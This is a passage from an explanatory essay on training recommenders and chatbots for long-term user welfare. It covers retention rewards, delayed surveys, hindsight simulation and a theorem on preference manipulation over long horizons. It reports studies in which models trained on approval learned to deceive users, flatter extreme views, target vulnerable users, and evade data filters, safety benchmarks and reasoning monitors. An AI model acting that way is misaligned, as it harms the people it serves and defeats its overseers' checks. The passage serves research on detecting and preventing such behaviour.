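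In a live test against a standard method of tuning the weights, users opened the app 0.45 per cent more often after about a hundred days. Daily users rose by 0.2 per cent and next-day retention by 0.053 per cent. Kuaishou counts these as large gains. They came from replacing the whole ranking policy, so any one video must affect retention far less.

### Pinterest's downstream rewards

A method developed at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, avoids both reinforcement learning and the wait to see whether users return. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) reward a recommendation for what the user does later in the same session or day, using behaviours that show the user is likely to return weeks later.

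To find such behaviours, the researchers looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them then became active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict who would make this change from one day's behaviour, starting with 174 measures such as saves, clicks and searches. The model's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.70, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, so its predictions were useful but weak.

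How people browsed was more closely tied to their later activity than how much they browsed. People who saved Pins, followed a chain of related Pins or engaged deeply with several subjects tended to be more active later. Glancing at many subjects also appeared to go with later activity, but the relationship reversed once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen. They acknowledge that their evidence linking deeper actions, longer sessions and faster return is observational. For example, people planning a kitchen may save more Pins and come back sooner because of that project.

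From these findings they built three kinds of label. The first adds up valuable actions, such as saves, downloads and screenshots, that follow a recommendation:

$$R^{\text{eng}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-1}r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the value of the user's $i$th later action and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The second is negative, and marks Pins that a user enlarges and abandons almost at once without doing anything valuable afterwards. The third marks Pins that a user engages with even though they are unlike all of the user's established interests.

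For the first two rewards, the ranking model learns to predict the label for each candidate Pin. Pinterest adds these predictions to its predictions of immediate clicks and saves, choosing weights to improve retention while leaving immediate engagement about the same. For the third, Pinterest doubles the weight of the marked examples in training. The third reward encourages the system to widen people's interests, which a shift penalty based on initial preferences would discourage.

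Pinterest tested each reward on its home feed for three to four weeks, with 1.5 per cent of traffic. The main measure was "successful sessions", in which a user takes at least one action, such as saving, searching or enlarging a Pin. The reward for downloads and screenshots raised successful sessions by 0.36 per cent, time in the app by 0.10 per cent and weekly users by 0.1 per cent. The reward for new interests raised successful sessions by 0.1 per cent and the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18 per cent.

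Pinterest initially gave a negative reward to any enlargement lasting under one second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less. Offline analysis showed that the dividing line for these users was nearer half a second. With a separate threshold for them, successful sessions rose by 0.16 per cent and time in the app by 0.35 per cent, and people hid or reported fewer Pins. Pinterest detected the original mistake, which the proxy had hidden, from a fall in use over the longer test rather than by asking people how they were.

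Apart from hiding and reporting, which are a kind of complaint, all of these results are about use. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which also reports gains in long-term retention, from an online experiment with 24 million users, gets a little closer to what people value by rewarding visits to content they had saved. But retention is still a platform's measure. It counts a person who finishes the kitchen and leaves satisfied as a loss, and a person who keeps scrolling at night and wishes they didn't as a success. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tenneholtz, in *Recommender Ecosystems*, write that most recommenders rarely try to assess users' true utility and rely on proxies such as return. Some outcomes never reach the platform at all, they add, such as whether a camera that somebody bought on its recommendation turned out to suit them. (How much anyone can infer about welfare from choices is a separate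 question.)

### Asking users months later

Surveys can measure things that logs don't contain. Platforms also often keep a *holdout*, a random set of users who don't get the changes that everybody else gets, which researchers can use as a comparison group when they study long-term welfare. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) uses Facebook's holdout to study how ads affect users' welfare over a long period. This method evaluates a product, but to train on later surveys, as Anderson and colleagues propose for chatbots, a developer also has to work out which of the system's many actions produced a user's answer.

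Suppose that each user of a chatbot has 300 conversations over three months and then rates their well-being from 0 to 10. Most of the variation has nothing to do with the chatbot, since people fall ill, change jobs and fall in love. Let the standard deviation of the answers be $\sigma=2$ points. If a developer assigns users at random to two versions and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

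$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

survey answers. Suppose one version is less flattering in all 300 conversations, and this raises well-being by 0.2 points. If every conversation contributes equally, the numbers are as follows.

| Conversations that differ | Effect on the survey | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 0.2 points | 1,570 |
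| 30 | 0.02 points | 157,000 |
| 1 | 0.00067 points | 141 million |

If only one user in ten answers the survey, the developer needs ten times as many users. Detecting an effect 300 times smaller takes 90,000 times as many people, because the required number grows with the square of the reduction. A training algorithm faces the same noise, even though it doesn't test each conversation separately, because it gets one survey answer for 300 conversations. It can learn from a delayed survey that a frequent habit is harmful, but it has almost no chance of identifying a single harmful reply.

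Delay is also a problem when the product keeps changing. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long experiments end up evaluating a series of updates instead of one fixed treatment. A developer that replaces its chatbot every two months would get three-month survey results for a version it had already replaced.

The users who answer the survey may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and harms 100 of them, who would rate their well-being at 3, while the other 900 would rate theirs at 7. The true average is 6.6. If 80 of the harmed users leave before the survey goes out, the average among the remaining 920 is 6.9. A harmless version that kept all its users and averaged 6.8 would be better for them but would score lower. If the harmful version drove out the last 20 harmed users as well, its score would rise to 7.0, so training on this survey would favour making unhappy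 users leave sooner.

Sigerson and colleagues describe a related "activity bias" in short experiments, which include too many heavy users and can miss inactive people altogether. A developer could avoid this bias in the survey by drawing the sample on the day users are assigned to a version and contacting all of them later, including those who have left. Some won't reply, and those who had the worst experience may be the least willing to. A retention metric does include these users, because it counts every departure as a loss, but it can't distinguish users who left harmed from those who left because they got what they came for.

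### Showing raters the consequences first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. They start from a weakness of the usual training on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Someone who rates shopping advice right after getting it has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's own claims influence the guess. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating estimate

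$$V^{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^{H}}\big[U(s;\theta)\big],\qquad V^{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}}\big[U(s;\theta)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as what the television can really do, and $U(s;\theta)$ is its expected value to a user with preferences $\theta$. In the first expression, $s$ comes from the user's beliefs $b^H$ after the conversation, so a false claim can raise the value. In the second, it comes from a *world model* $P^W$, which predicts outcomes without seeing the conversation, so lying about the television doesn't change the prediction. The world model can make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by what it tells the user, so training doesn't reward it for trying.

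The researchers tested this in shopping, restaurant recommendation and advice on online courses. In the shopping task, a customer chooses among three products and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of the products' features, which the customer can learn about only by asking. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and chose the store whose service it preferred. Under ordinary feedback, it chose the store right after the conversations. Under *partial hindsight*, it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement, and under *oracle hindsight*, it first received the full information. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons to train two smaller models and another 1,000 for validation.

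A customer's "true utility" is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy something that fails their requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. With ordinary feedback, one of the trained models, Llama-2-7B, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. When the chatbot's own, much weaker model simulated the outcomes, true utility was still 0.12. In the other two tasks, ordinary feedback also raised immediate satisfaction and lowered true utility.

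Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, each of whom shopped in one of ten scenarios with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Measure | Ordinary feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
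| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

Judging by the first row, a company would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study is good evidence that raters who know the outcome give better feedback about false claims. It is weaker evidence about long-term welfare, because the median participant finished in under five minutes, the purchases were imaginary, and the researchers supplied the requirement.

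Hindsight also removes only the deceptions that it reveals. In a failure that the researchers report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended one for \$950 and called it the only suitable model, although another with adjustable racks cost \$770. The customer's purchase met the requirement, so partial hindsight gave no sign that anything was wrong. The simulation can also stop too early. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from looking only $N$ steps ahead is at most

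$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, looking ninety days ahead still leaves an error of up to 40 per cent of the largest possible difference in total value.

Simulated hindsight solves the attribution problem because every conversation gets its own outcome, and no user can leave before giving a rating. But it doesn't show how months of using a system affect a person. Liang and colleagues keep the preferences $\theta$ fixed in their mathematics, and in their experiments the customer who wants 8K at the start still wants it when the television arrives. The new information corrects the customer's beliefs but doesn't change what they want.

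A user may judge a system differently after it has changed her. If a simulation had shown Ines her later reading habits on the first day, she would have marked the feed down, but after twenty real sessions she rates it highly. Judging the simulated outcome by her first-day preferences would therefore have caught a change that a later survey would miss. Like an initial-preference baseline, it could also have counted against a change she would have welcomed. Simulation does not protect users if the conversation itself changes what the rater wants. A chatbot that persuades a customer to stop caring about 8K can sell a cheaper television, and the customer will be satisfied even after a perfectly accurate simulation.

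## Whether a longer horizon brings back the incentive to manipulate

People who want to penalize preference shifts are wary of long horizons because of cases like the customer who is talked out of caring about 8K resolution. People who favour long-term training reply that manipulation usually turns out badly, so a system that plans far enough ahead will avoid it. In simple models, a longer horizon can either encourage or discourage manipulation, depending on how the payoffs are spread over time.

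### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues argue against long horizons using the example of Bob, who dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. At each step, a recommender either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. His valuations are the same as Diana's. In his natural state he values the content at −100 and being left alone at 10, and after one exposure he values more of it at 100. If the recommender then does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state. The recommender's reward at each step is Bob's valuation at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. They argue that recommenders trained on clicks work in much the same way, because a click reflects what a person wants when they click.

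Over $H$ steps, constant conspiracy content earns

$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2),$$

while leaving Bob alone earns $10H$. Influence is ahead when $100(H-2)>10H$, which means from three steps onwards. Over ten steps it earns 800 against 100, and each further step adds 90 to the lead. A discount factor prevents this only if it is very steep. If the process never ends, influencing Bob pays whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.55, and Kuaishou's retention system used 0.95.

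Someone might object that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first valuation should be far below −100. To deter a recommender with a horizon of $H$ steps, it would have to be below $-(90H-100)$, or −32,750 for daily recommendations over a year. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets Bob's original self set its number in response to his later self's. If the later Bob may do the same, he can raise his own valuations until influencing him is again the recommender's best strategy, and the two selves will keep changing their numbers in response to each other.

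### Theorem 1

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about users who can have either of two reward functions. The user starts with cognitive state $\theta_0$ in a world state $s_0$. In some state that the system can reach, an influence action changes the user permanently to $\theta_1$ and leaves the world in state $s_1$. Write $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ for the average real-time reward per step that a policy $\pi$ earns in the very long run from that starting point:

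$$\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac1h\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never change the user. The theorem says that if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi,s_1,\theta_1)-\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_0)>\epsilon$$

for a positive $\epsilon$, then every optimal policy influences the user once the horizon is long enough. In words, if the changed user can yield more reward per step than the unchanged user ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will make the change.

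This holds because influence has a limited cost and a lead that keeps growing. With finitely many states and no chance events, every fixed policy eventually goes round a loop, so it has a definite average. Let $g_1$ be the average after influence and $g_0$ the best average without it. Over $H$ steps, the influencing policy earns at least $g_1H-c_1$, where $c_1$ is a constant that covers the cost of reaching the right state and changing the user. A policy that leaves the user alone earns at most $g_0H+c_0$, for another constant $c_0$. Influence is therefore certain to win once

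$$H>\frac{c_0+c_1}{g_1-g_0}.$$

For Bob, $g_1$ is 100, $g_0$ is 10, $c_1$ is 200 and $c_0$ is 0, which gives 2.2 steps, the same threshold as before.

Strictly, Bob's case falls outside the theorem, which assumes that the user can't change back. It also assumes only two reward functions, deterministic transitions, and reward that always follows the user's current preferences. Some of these assumptions simplify the proof but matter less to the result. Suppose that Bob sometimes recovers despite the content, with probability $p$ after each step he spends as a conspiracy theorist. The recommender then takes the initial loss again whenever he recovers, and its average reward falls to $100(1-p)/(1+p)$. That is still more than 10 unless $p$ is above about 0.82.

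The assumption about which preferences to score by matters much more. If designers scored every step by Bob's original preferences, conspiracy content would lose 100 points each time and would never be worth showing.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. If changing a user loses 1,000 points and then gains an extra 0.1 per step, the change raises the total only after 10,000 steps, which may be a longer horizon than any company uses in training. The theorem also doesn't show that the influence is bad, since it applies equally to a tutor whose pupils come to enjoy mathematics. And it describes optimal policies, which training may fail to find.

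### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons were the safer choice. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If a way of changing someone takes twenty steps, a system trained on five-step episodes can't complete it during training, so it can't learn that the change leads to higher reward. Short episodes therefore rule out both slow manipulation and teaching someone a difficult idea over many lessons.

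A longer horizon also gives a recommender more time to benefit from influencing a user. It could change Bob in a single step at any horizon, but with a horizon of one or two steps, doing so would reduce its total reward. As the horizon grows, many kinds of influence probably become possible first and start to increase total reward only at still longer horizons.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon includes delayed losses, such as those from clickbait. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to clickbait because a disillusioned user yields less reward per step than a trusting one.

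These effects can combine so that lengthening the horizon doesn't remove the incentive to influence users. In one contrived example from the paper's appendix, influence earns 1 point at every step, while leaving the user alone earns almost nothing at first and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is therefore the better policy at every odd horizon and the worse one at every even horizon, however long the horizon gets. The researchers don't expect to find real cases like this. They think it more likely that a system has several kinds of influence available, each with its own threshold. In their hypothetical example, a platform lengthens its horizon to get rid of clickbait, but the longer horizon gives it an incentive to get users addicted.

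The examples of Bob and the clickbait reader show how this can leave designers with no safe horizon. Suppose one recommender serves both users and replans at each step. With the payoffs used so far, a horizon of exactly two steps protects both, since clickbait no longer gives the highest total payoff and conspiracy content doesn't yet. But if Bob's first exposure lost 50 points instead of 100, influencing him would earn 50 over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Then no horizon would protect both users, because a one-step recommender would serve clickbait and any recommender with a longer horizon would serve Bob conspiracy content.

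Myopia protects users only from influence that takes time to raise the reward, while foresight protects them only from influence whose harm eventually lowers the reward within the system's horizon. In the 2022 recommender simulation, the unpenalized long-horizon system scored worse than the myopic one by users' initial and natural preferences because the harm never lowered its reward.

Either failure could explain the worst cases with chatbots. Anderson and colleagues cite a widely reported account of a user whose speculative late-night chat became an all-consuming story. Over days of continuous use, the chatbot kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep, eating and grip on reality deteriorated. They blame training that rewards the next reply. A system trained on time spent over the following week would have done no better, because those days would have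 scored well on that measure, though they would probably have scored badly on a measure of the user's health a month later.

### Manipulation within one or two turns

Williams and colleagues tested what language models learn when trained on users' approval. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, talk to users played by other language models, which also decided whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the best and worst conversations, then repeated the process with the updated model. They used four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations in all.

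| Setting | Turns | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Booking a trip | 2 | No mention of a failed booking | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | A pleasant experience after acting | To leave out the drawbacks and push the user to act |
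| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The same pattern appeared in several Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In those runs every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users were independent and gave sensible feedback, but some, whom they call "gameable", were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and approved when it encouraged them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the background text did not describe the gameable users as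 gullible.

This finding implies that manipulation is hard to detect in an average. If a chatbot lowers the well-being of 2 per cent of its users by one point on a ten-point scale, the average falls by 0.02 points. Detecting an effect of that size took about 157,000 replies per group in the earlier survey example.

A model trained on one-turn therapy conversations, the shortest possible horizon, still learned to target vulnerable people. This is strong evidence against the view that myopia makes a chatbot safe. Myopia fails here partly because the user rates the reply after reading it, so the reply can affect the rating within a single step. Similarly, if Bob rates the recommender after it has changed him, it gains reward by influencing him even at a horizon of one. But these models mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had, such as a wish for encouragement or an inability to see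 that a booking had failed. The experiment did not test whether a system would work for weeks to create a new weakness.

The setting closest to Bob's is advice on risky actions. In it, a nudge in the first turn led the user to do something enjoyable but harmful, and the user's good mood could raise later ratings. The researchers themselves call this setup unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harm did not clearly increase compared with one or two steps. They think their training method was too weak for the longer task, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve. This prediction is reasonable and agrees with Theorem 1 wherever the theorem's condition holds, but the experiment provides no evidence for it. The failure at ten steps also does not show that long horizons are safe.

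### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. The models remained harmful in the therapy setting but scored better on safety tests, so a developer could have thought the problem was solved.

Filtering the training data worked better. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it flagged as harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training with such a filter favours manipulation that the filter misses, and a penalty on measured preference shifts could have the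 same weakness if the measurement has gaps.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often gave the manipulative models about the same scores as before training, and any difference disappeared when only 2 per cent of users were gameable. The models' written reasoning was also misleading, because it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while proposing to deceive the user for the user's own good. A monitor that looked for stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases.

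The hindsight training that Liang and colleagues developed addresses the cause of the problem by changing what the rater knows. The researchers trained models only on shopping conversations, then tested them on three general benchmarks covering truthfulness, invented facts, sycophancy and privacy. Ordinary feedback, which had taught models to mislead shoppers, also made them perform worse on these benchmarks than they had before training. Simulated hindsight gave better results than the other methods. Williams and colleagues likewise found that harmful behaviour often carried over from one of their settings to another, even though it barely showed up on their benchmarks.

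Another 2025 project, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, uses reinforcement learning over several turns to reduce deception, because deception has persisted through both safety training and human feedback. Multi-turn training could discourage a lie that the user discovers two turns later, but it wouldn't help if the user never found out.

More recent work has concentrated on detecting manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies how to measure and detect manipulation that targets users' vulnerabilities. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses real participants rather than simulated users. People in the United States, the United Kingdom and India interacted with a model about public policy, finance or health, and some of their decisions had real stakes. The researchers measured how often the model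 used manipulative techniques and, separately, whether participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. Measuring these separately is useful because a clumsy attempt at manipulation may have no effect, and a conversation may persuade someone without containing anything a checker would recognize as manipulation.

### True welfare and reported welfare

The dispute about horizons changes with what a system's reward measures. Suppose first that designers had a true measure of welfare, which goes up only when a person's life goes better. Theorem 1 would still apply, and a system with a long horizon would still influence its users. But the theorem's condition would now mean that the changed person is better off, on average, than the unchanged person could have been, so a long horizon would be an advantage. The remaining danger would be a horizon that ended before the harm from some change appeared.

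Nobody has such a measure, and the usual substitute is to ask people. Write $m$ for the answer a user gives, $w$ for their true welfare and $b$ for the error in the answer, so that

$$m=w+b.$$

An action that changes the user raises the reward whenever $\Delta w+\Delta b>0$. This can happen even when $\Delta w$ is negative, if the change makes the user's answer sufficiently more favourable.

Suppose a lonely man, Tom, talks to a chatbot every evening, and in three months he will rate his life from 0 to 10. The chatbot could persuade him to join a choir, which would raise both his welfare and his answer by 0.6 points. Or it could persuade him that friends are overrated, which would lower his welfare by 0.5 points but raise his answer by 0.8, because he would stop minding that he is alone. In that case $\Delta b$ is 1.3. Training on the survey favours the second option, because 0.8 is more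 than 0.6.

A later survey would correct this if the isolation eventually makes Tom miserable in a way he notices. His answer after two years would then be low, and training on it would favour the choir. If he remains convinced, delaying a single survey changes nothing, and repeated surveys only add to the chatbot's reward. His case then has the same structure as Bob's. The longer horizon helps to the extent that later experience corrects the user's report, and people differ in how readily that happens. A false claim about a television is easy to correct because the television arrives, but someone who has lowered his standards for his own life may never encounter such evidence.

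Some records are harder to inflate than survey answers. Persuading Tom that money doesn't matter won't by itself pay off his debts, and persuading him that he is well rested won't lengthen his sleep. But these records cover only part of a person's welfare. A system rewarded for them could still neglect or sacrifice the rest, so they are more useful for checking the survey than for replacing it.

### An experiment that would settle how often it happens

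Neither Theorem 1 nor the simulations can show how often training on reported welfare would inflate the reports. The missing experiment would train chatbots on users' delayed reports of well-being and compare those reports with evidence that the chatbot cannot easily distort by influencing the user.

Researchers could train three versions of one model. One would learn from immediate ratings, another from users' reports after a week, and a third from their reports after six months. Researchers would randomly assign consenting adults to one of these versions or the original model, and all four groups would use their model for the same purposes, such as companionship, health advice and study. The one-week and six-month reports would use the same questions, so that only the horizon differed between those two versions.

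Before anyone used a chatbot, participants would write down what they hoped for and what kinds of change they would not want. This follows Liang and colleagues, who fixed a shopper's requirement before the conversation and used it to calculate true utility. At the end, researchers would compare the participants' reports with records of sleep, spending and social contact, and with the judgments of friends who didn't know which version the participant had used. The goals written at the start would count against changes that people later welcomed for good reasons, so the friends' judgments are needed as well. Researchers would also score the conversations for manipulative techniques, as in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

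If the six-month version raised reported well-being while the independent measures stayed flat or fell, and this gap was wider than under the one-week version, the longer horizon would have brought back the incentive to manipulate. If reports and independent measures rose together, supporters of long-term training would have the evidence they now lack. The share of users whose reports improved while their independent measures got worse, minus the same share in the untrained group, would estimate how common the problem is.

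Researchers would have to analyze vulnerable users separately. Suppose these users make up 2 per cent of participants and the effect on them is one point, with the same spread of answers as before. If researchers identify them in advance, they need about 63 vulnerable users in each group, which means recruiting about 3,150 people per group. If they look only at the overall average, they again need 157,000 per group.

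Training on real people for long enough would be slow, and it would be wrong to let a model practise on them until it learned to do harm. Williams and colleagues gave cost and ethics as reasons for using simulated users. A compromise would be to train on simulated users whose preferences change over many months, then give only the finished models to volunteers, with a human able to stop any conversation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper on the misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences, El and Zou (2025) see substantial promise in training on simulated users. But a simulator can reveal manipulation only if its users can be changed in the same ways as real people, and Williams and colleagues' ten-step runs suggest that the training would also have to improve.

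## Which of a user's changing preferences should judge the outcome

Tom, the lonely man whose chatbot persuades him that friends are overrated, rates his life higher afterwards. Anyone who calls this manipulation is judging the outcome by his earlier preferences rather than his later ones. Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper with a case where that choice is harder. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it goes against either her earlier preference or her present one. If its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may also have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then end up satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified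 her when she gave the first instruction.

Both remedies require designers to decide which of a user's changing preferences to judge the outcome by. They do this when they choose a baseline or a survey date, often without noticing that the choice is a moral one.

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have. In symbols, there is no policy $\pi$ such that

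$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta.$$

Bob's case is ambiguous. In his natural state, he wants the recommender never to show him conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he becomes one, he wants it always to show him such content, even if he stops believing. More data about Bob would not resolve the ambiguity, because the researchers already assume that designers know both reward functions and how Bob moves between them.

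Even with a single reward function that takes Bob's cognitive state as an input, designers would have to decide whether the converted Bob's enjoyment counts. If they score each step by Bob's state at the time, they are using real-time reward again, which favours converting him.

### Four standards

Carroll and colleagues compare several ways to choose the reward function used to evaluate each step. Four of them correspond roughly to versions of the two remedies.

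| Standard | What training maximizes, on average | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Shift penalties with an initial baseline; frozen preference models |
| Natural preferences | $\sum_t\sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Shift penalties and path-specific objectives that use a natural trajectory |
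| Final preferences | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Later surveys |
| Privileged preferences | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | A fixed index of well-being |

Here $\theta_0$ is the person's cognitive state at the start and $\theta_H$ is their state at the end. The natural standard weights each reward function by the probability that the person would have held it at that step without the system. The privileged state $\theta^*$ is the state that designers consider correct, and the person may never be in it.

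The methods match these standards only loosely. The 2022 shift penalty, for example, also counts current preferences. Simulated hindsight keeps the shopper's preferences fixed, so it is closer to the initial standard than to the final one. People rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, so ordinary chatbot training resembles the final standard if we think of the reply as changing its reader word by word.

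### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues adapted their example of Derek from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and value each step of it at −10.

Suppose that Derek, while ambitious, values each step of a poet's life at 10, and that ordinary life is worth 0 to him before and after the change. If the assistant persuades him at the first of ten steps, he spends the other nine as a poet. Those nine steps are worth −90 by the preferences he has while living them, but 90 by his initial preferences, so training on his initial preferences favours persuading him. Natural preferences lead to the same policy, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

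Ignoring preference change therefore doesn't prevent harmful influence. Designers freeze preferences so that a system gains nothing by changing them, and Derek's assistant gains nothing from his dislike of poetry. But it does gain from his being a poet, which causes the dislike, and its reward doesn't account for his unhappiness. Farquhar and colleagues would call this a side effect on an unstable state. Carroll and colleagues point out that in such examples the later person can be arbitrarily unhappy.

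The 2022 penalty fails here too. With its three valuations weighted equally, each step as a poet scores −10 by Derek's current preferences, 10 by his initial ones and 10 by his natural ones. The total is 10, compared with 0 for ordinary life, so the assistant still encourages him. A heavy enough penalty on the change in his preferences itself would stop the assistant from doing so.

Some readers may think the assistant is right. Derek said that he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and people sometimes admire those who make that choice. Carroll and colleagues judge the outcome undesirable but acknowledge that others could object to their verdicts on such examples.

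### Lock-in

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when designers record his preferences. The recommender's best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he recovered by chance, the best policy would be to convert him again, whatever he now wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*, a term they adapted from discussions of whether advanced AI could fix a society's values in place.

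In another of their examples, a person and a robot cook together in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. The person wants a high score but also enjoys particular jobs, and doing a job makes them enjoy it more. Suppose they at first enjoy only delivering finished soups. They wander across the kitchen and notice they could easily put an onion in a pot on the way back, which would raise the score. If they did, they would come to like both jobs equally and start carrying more onions. A robot trained on their initial preferences would block their way to the pot, because carrying onions would lead them to deliver fewer soups.

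Designers could record preferences again every few months, but this may not end the lock-in, because a person whom the system has kept from changing may report the same preferences again. Users sometimes want lock-in, though, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests.

### Final preferences

People often understand their lives better in retrospect, which is a good reason to judge the outcome by their final preferences. But this standard permits more influence than the others. Under real-time reward, converting Bob loses 100 points at first, so it scores higher than leaving him alone only over three or more steps. Under final preferences, the converted Bob looks back on his conversion and values it at 100, so converting him scores higher even over one step, by 100 to 10. Over ten steps, the totals are 1,000 and 100. An objection made along the way has no effect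 on the score if the person no longer holds it at the end.

Judging outcomes by final preferences also rewards good timing. In Derek's case, the best policy in the paper's appendix encourages him at every step except the last, when it leaves him alone. He then gives up poetry and regains his ambition, and the ambitious Derek approves of years that he disliked at the time. A company could get a similar result by surveying users when they are most likely to remember its product fondly.

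### A privileged standard

Designers can fix the standard in advance so that a system can't change how it is judged. An index of well-being that always gave friendship the same weight would still count Tom's isolation as a loss after he stopped minding it. But designers would have to justify that weight to someone who had chosen solitude for good reasons. And if they judged outcomes by Derek's ambition, the assistant would still push him into poetry and so away from the preferences they had chosen as the standard.

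Another option is to judge the outcome by what people would want under ideal conditions, such as if they knew more and thought faster, as in Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, doubts that this removes the conflict, because what fully informed people want still depends on their character, which the choice may change. If designers defined ideal preferences as those that track what is objectively desirable, people's ideal preferences would agree, but the judgment would then rest on what is objectively desirable rather than on the preferences.

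The table shows the best policy under each standard, according to the appendix.

| Standard | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana, the tired gym user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage | Show clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural | Leave alone | Encourage | Show clickbait | Leave alone |
| Final | Convert | Encourage until the last step | Show news | Nudge |
| Privileged | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |

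The first two rows agree because none of these users would have changed without the system. The rows would differ for Charlie, the therapy patient who was going to question his unhealthy thoughts anyway. The final standard does worst in Bob's case. It does best on clickbait, because disillusioned users value everything less.

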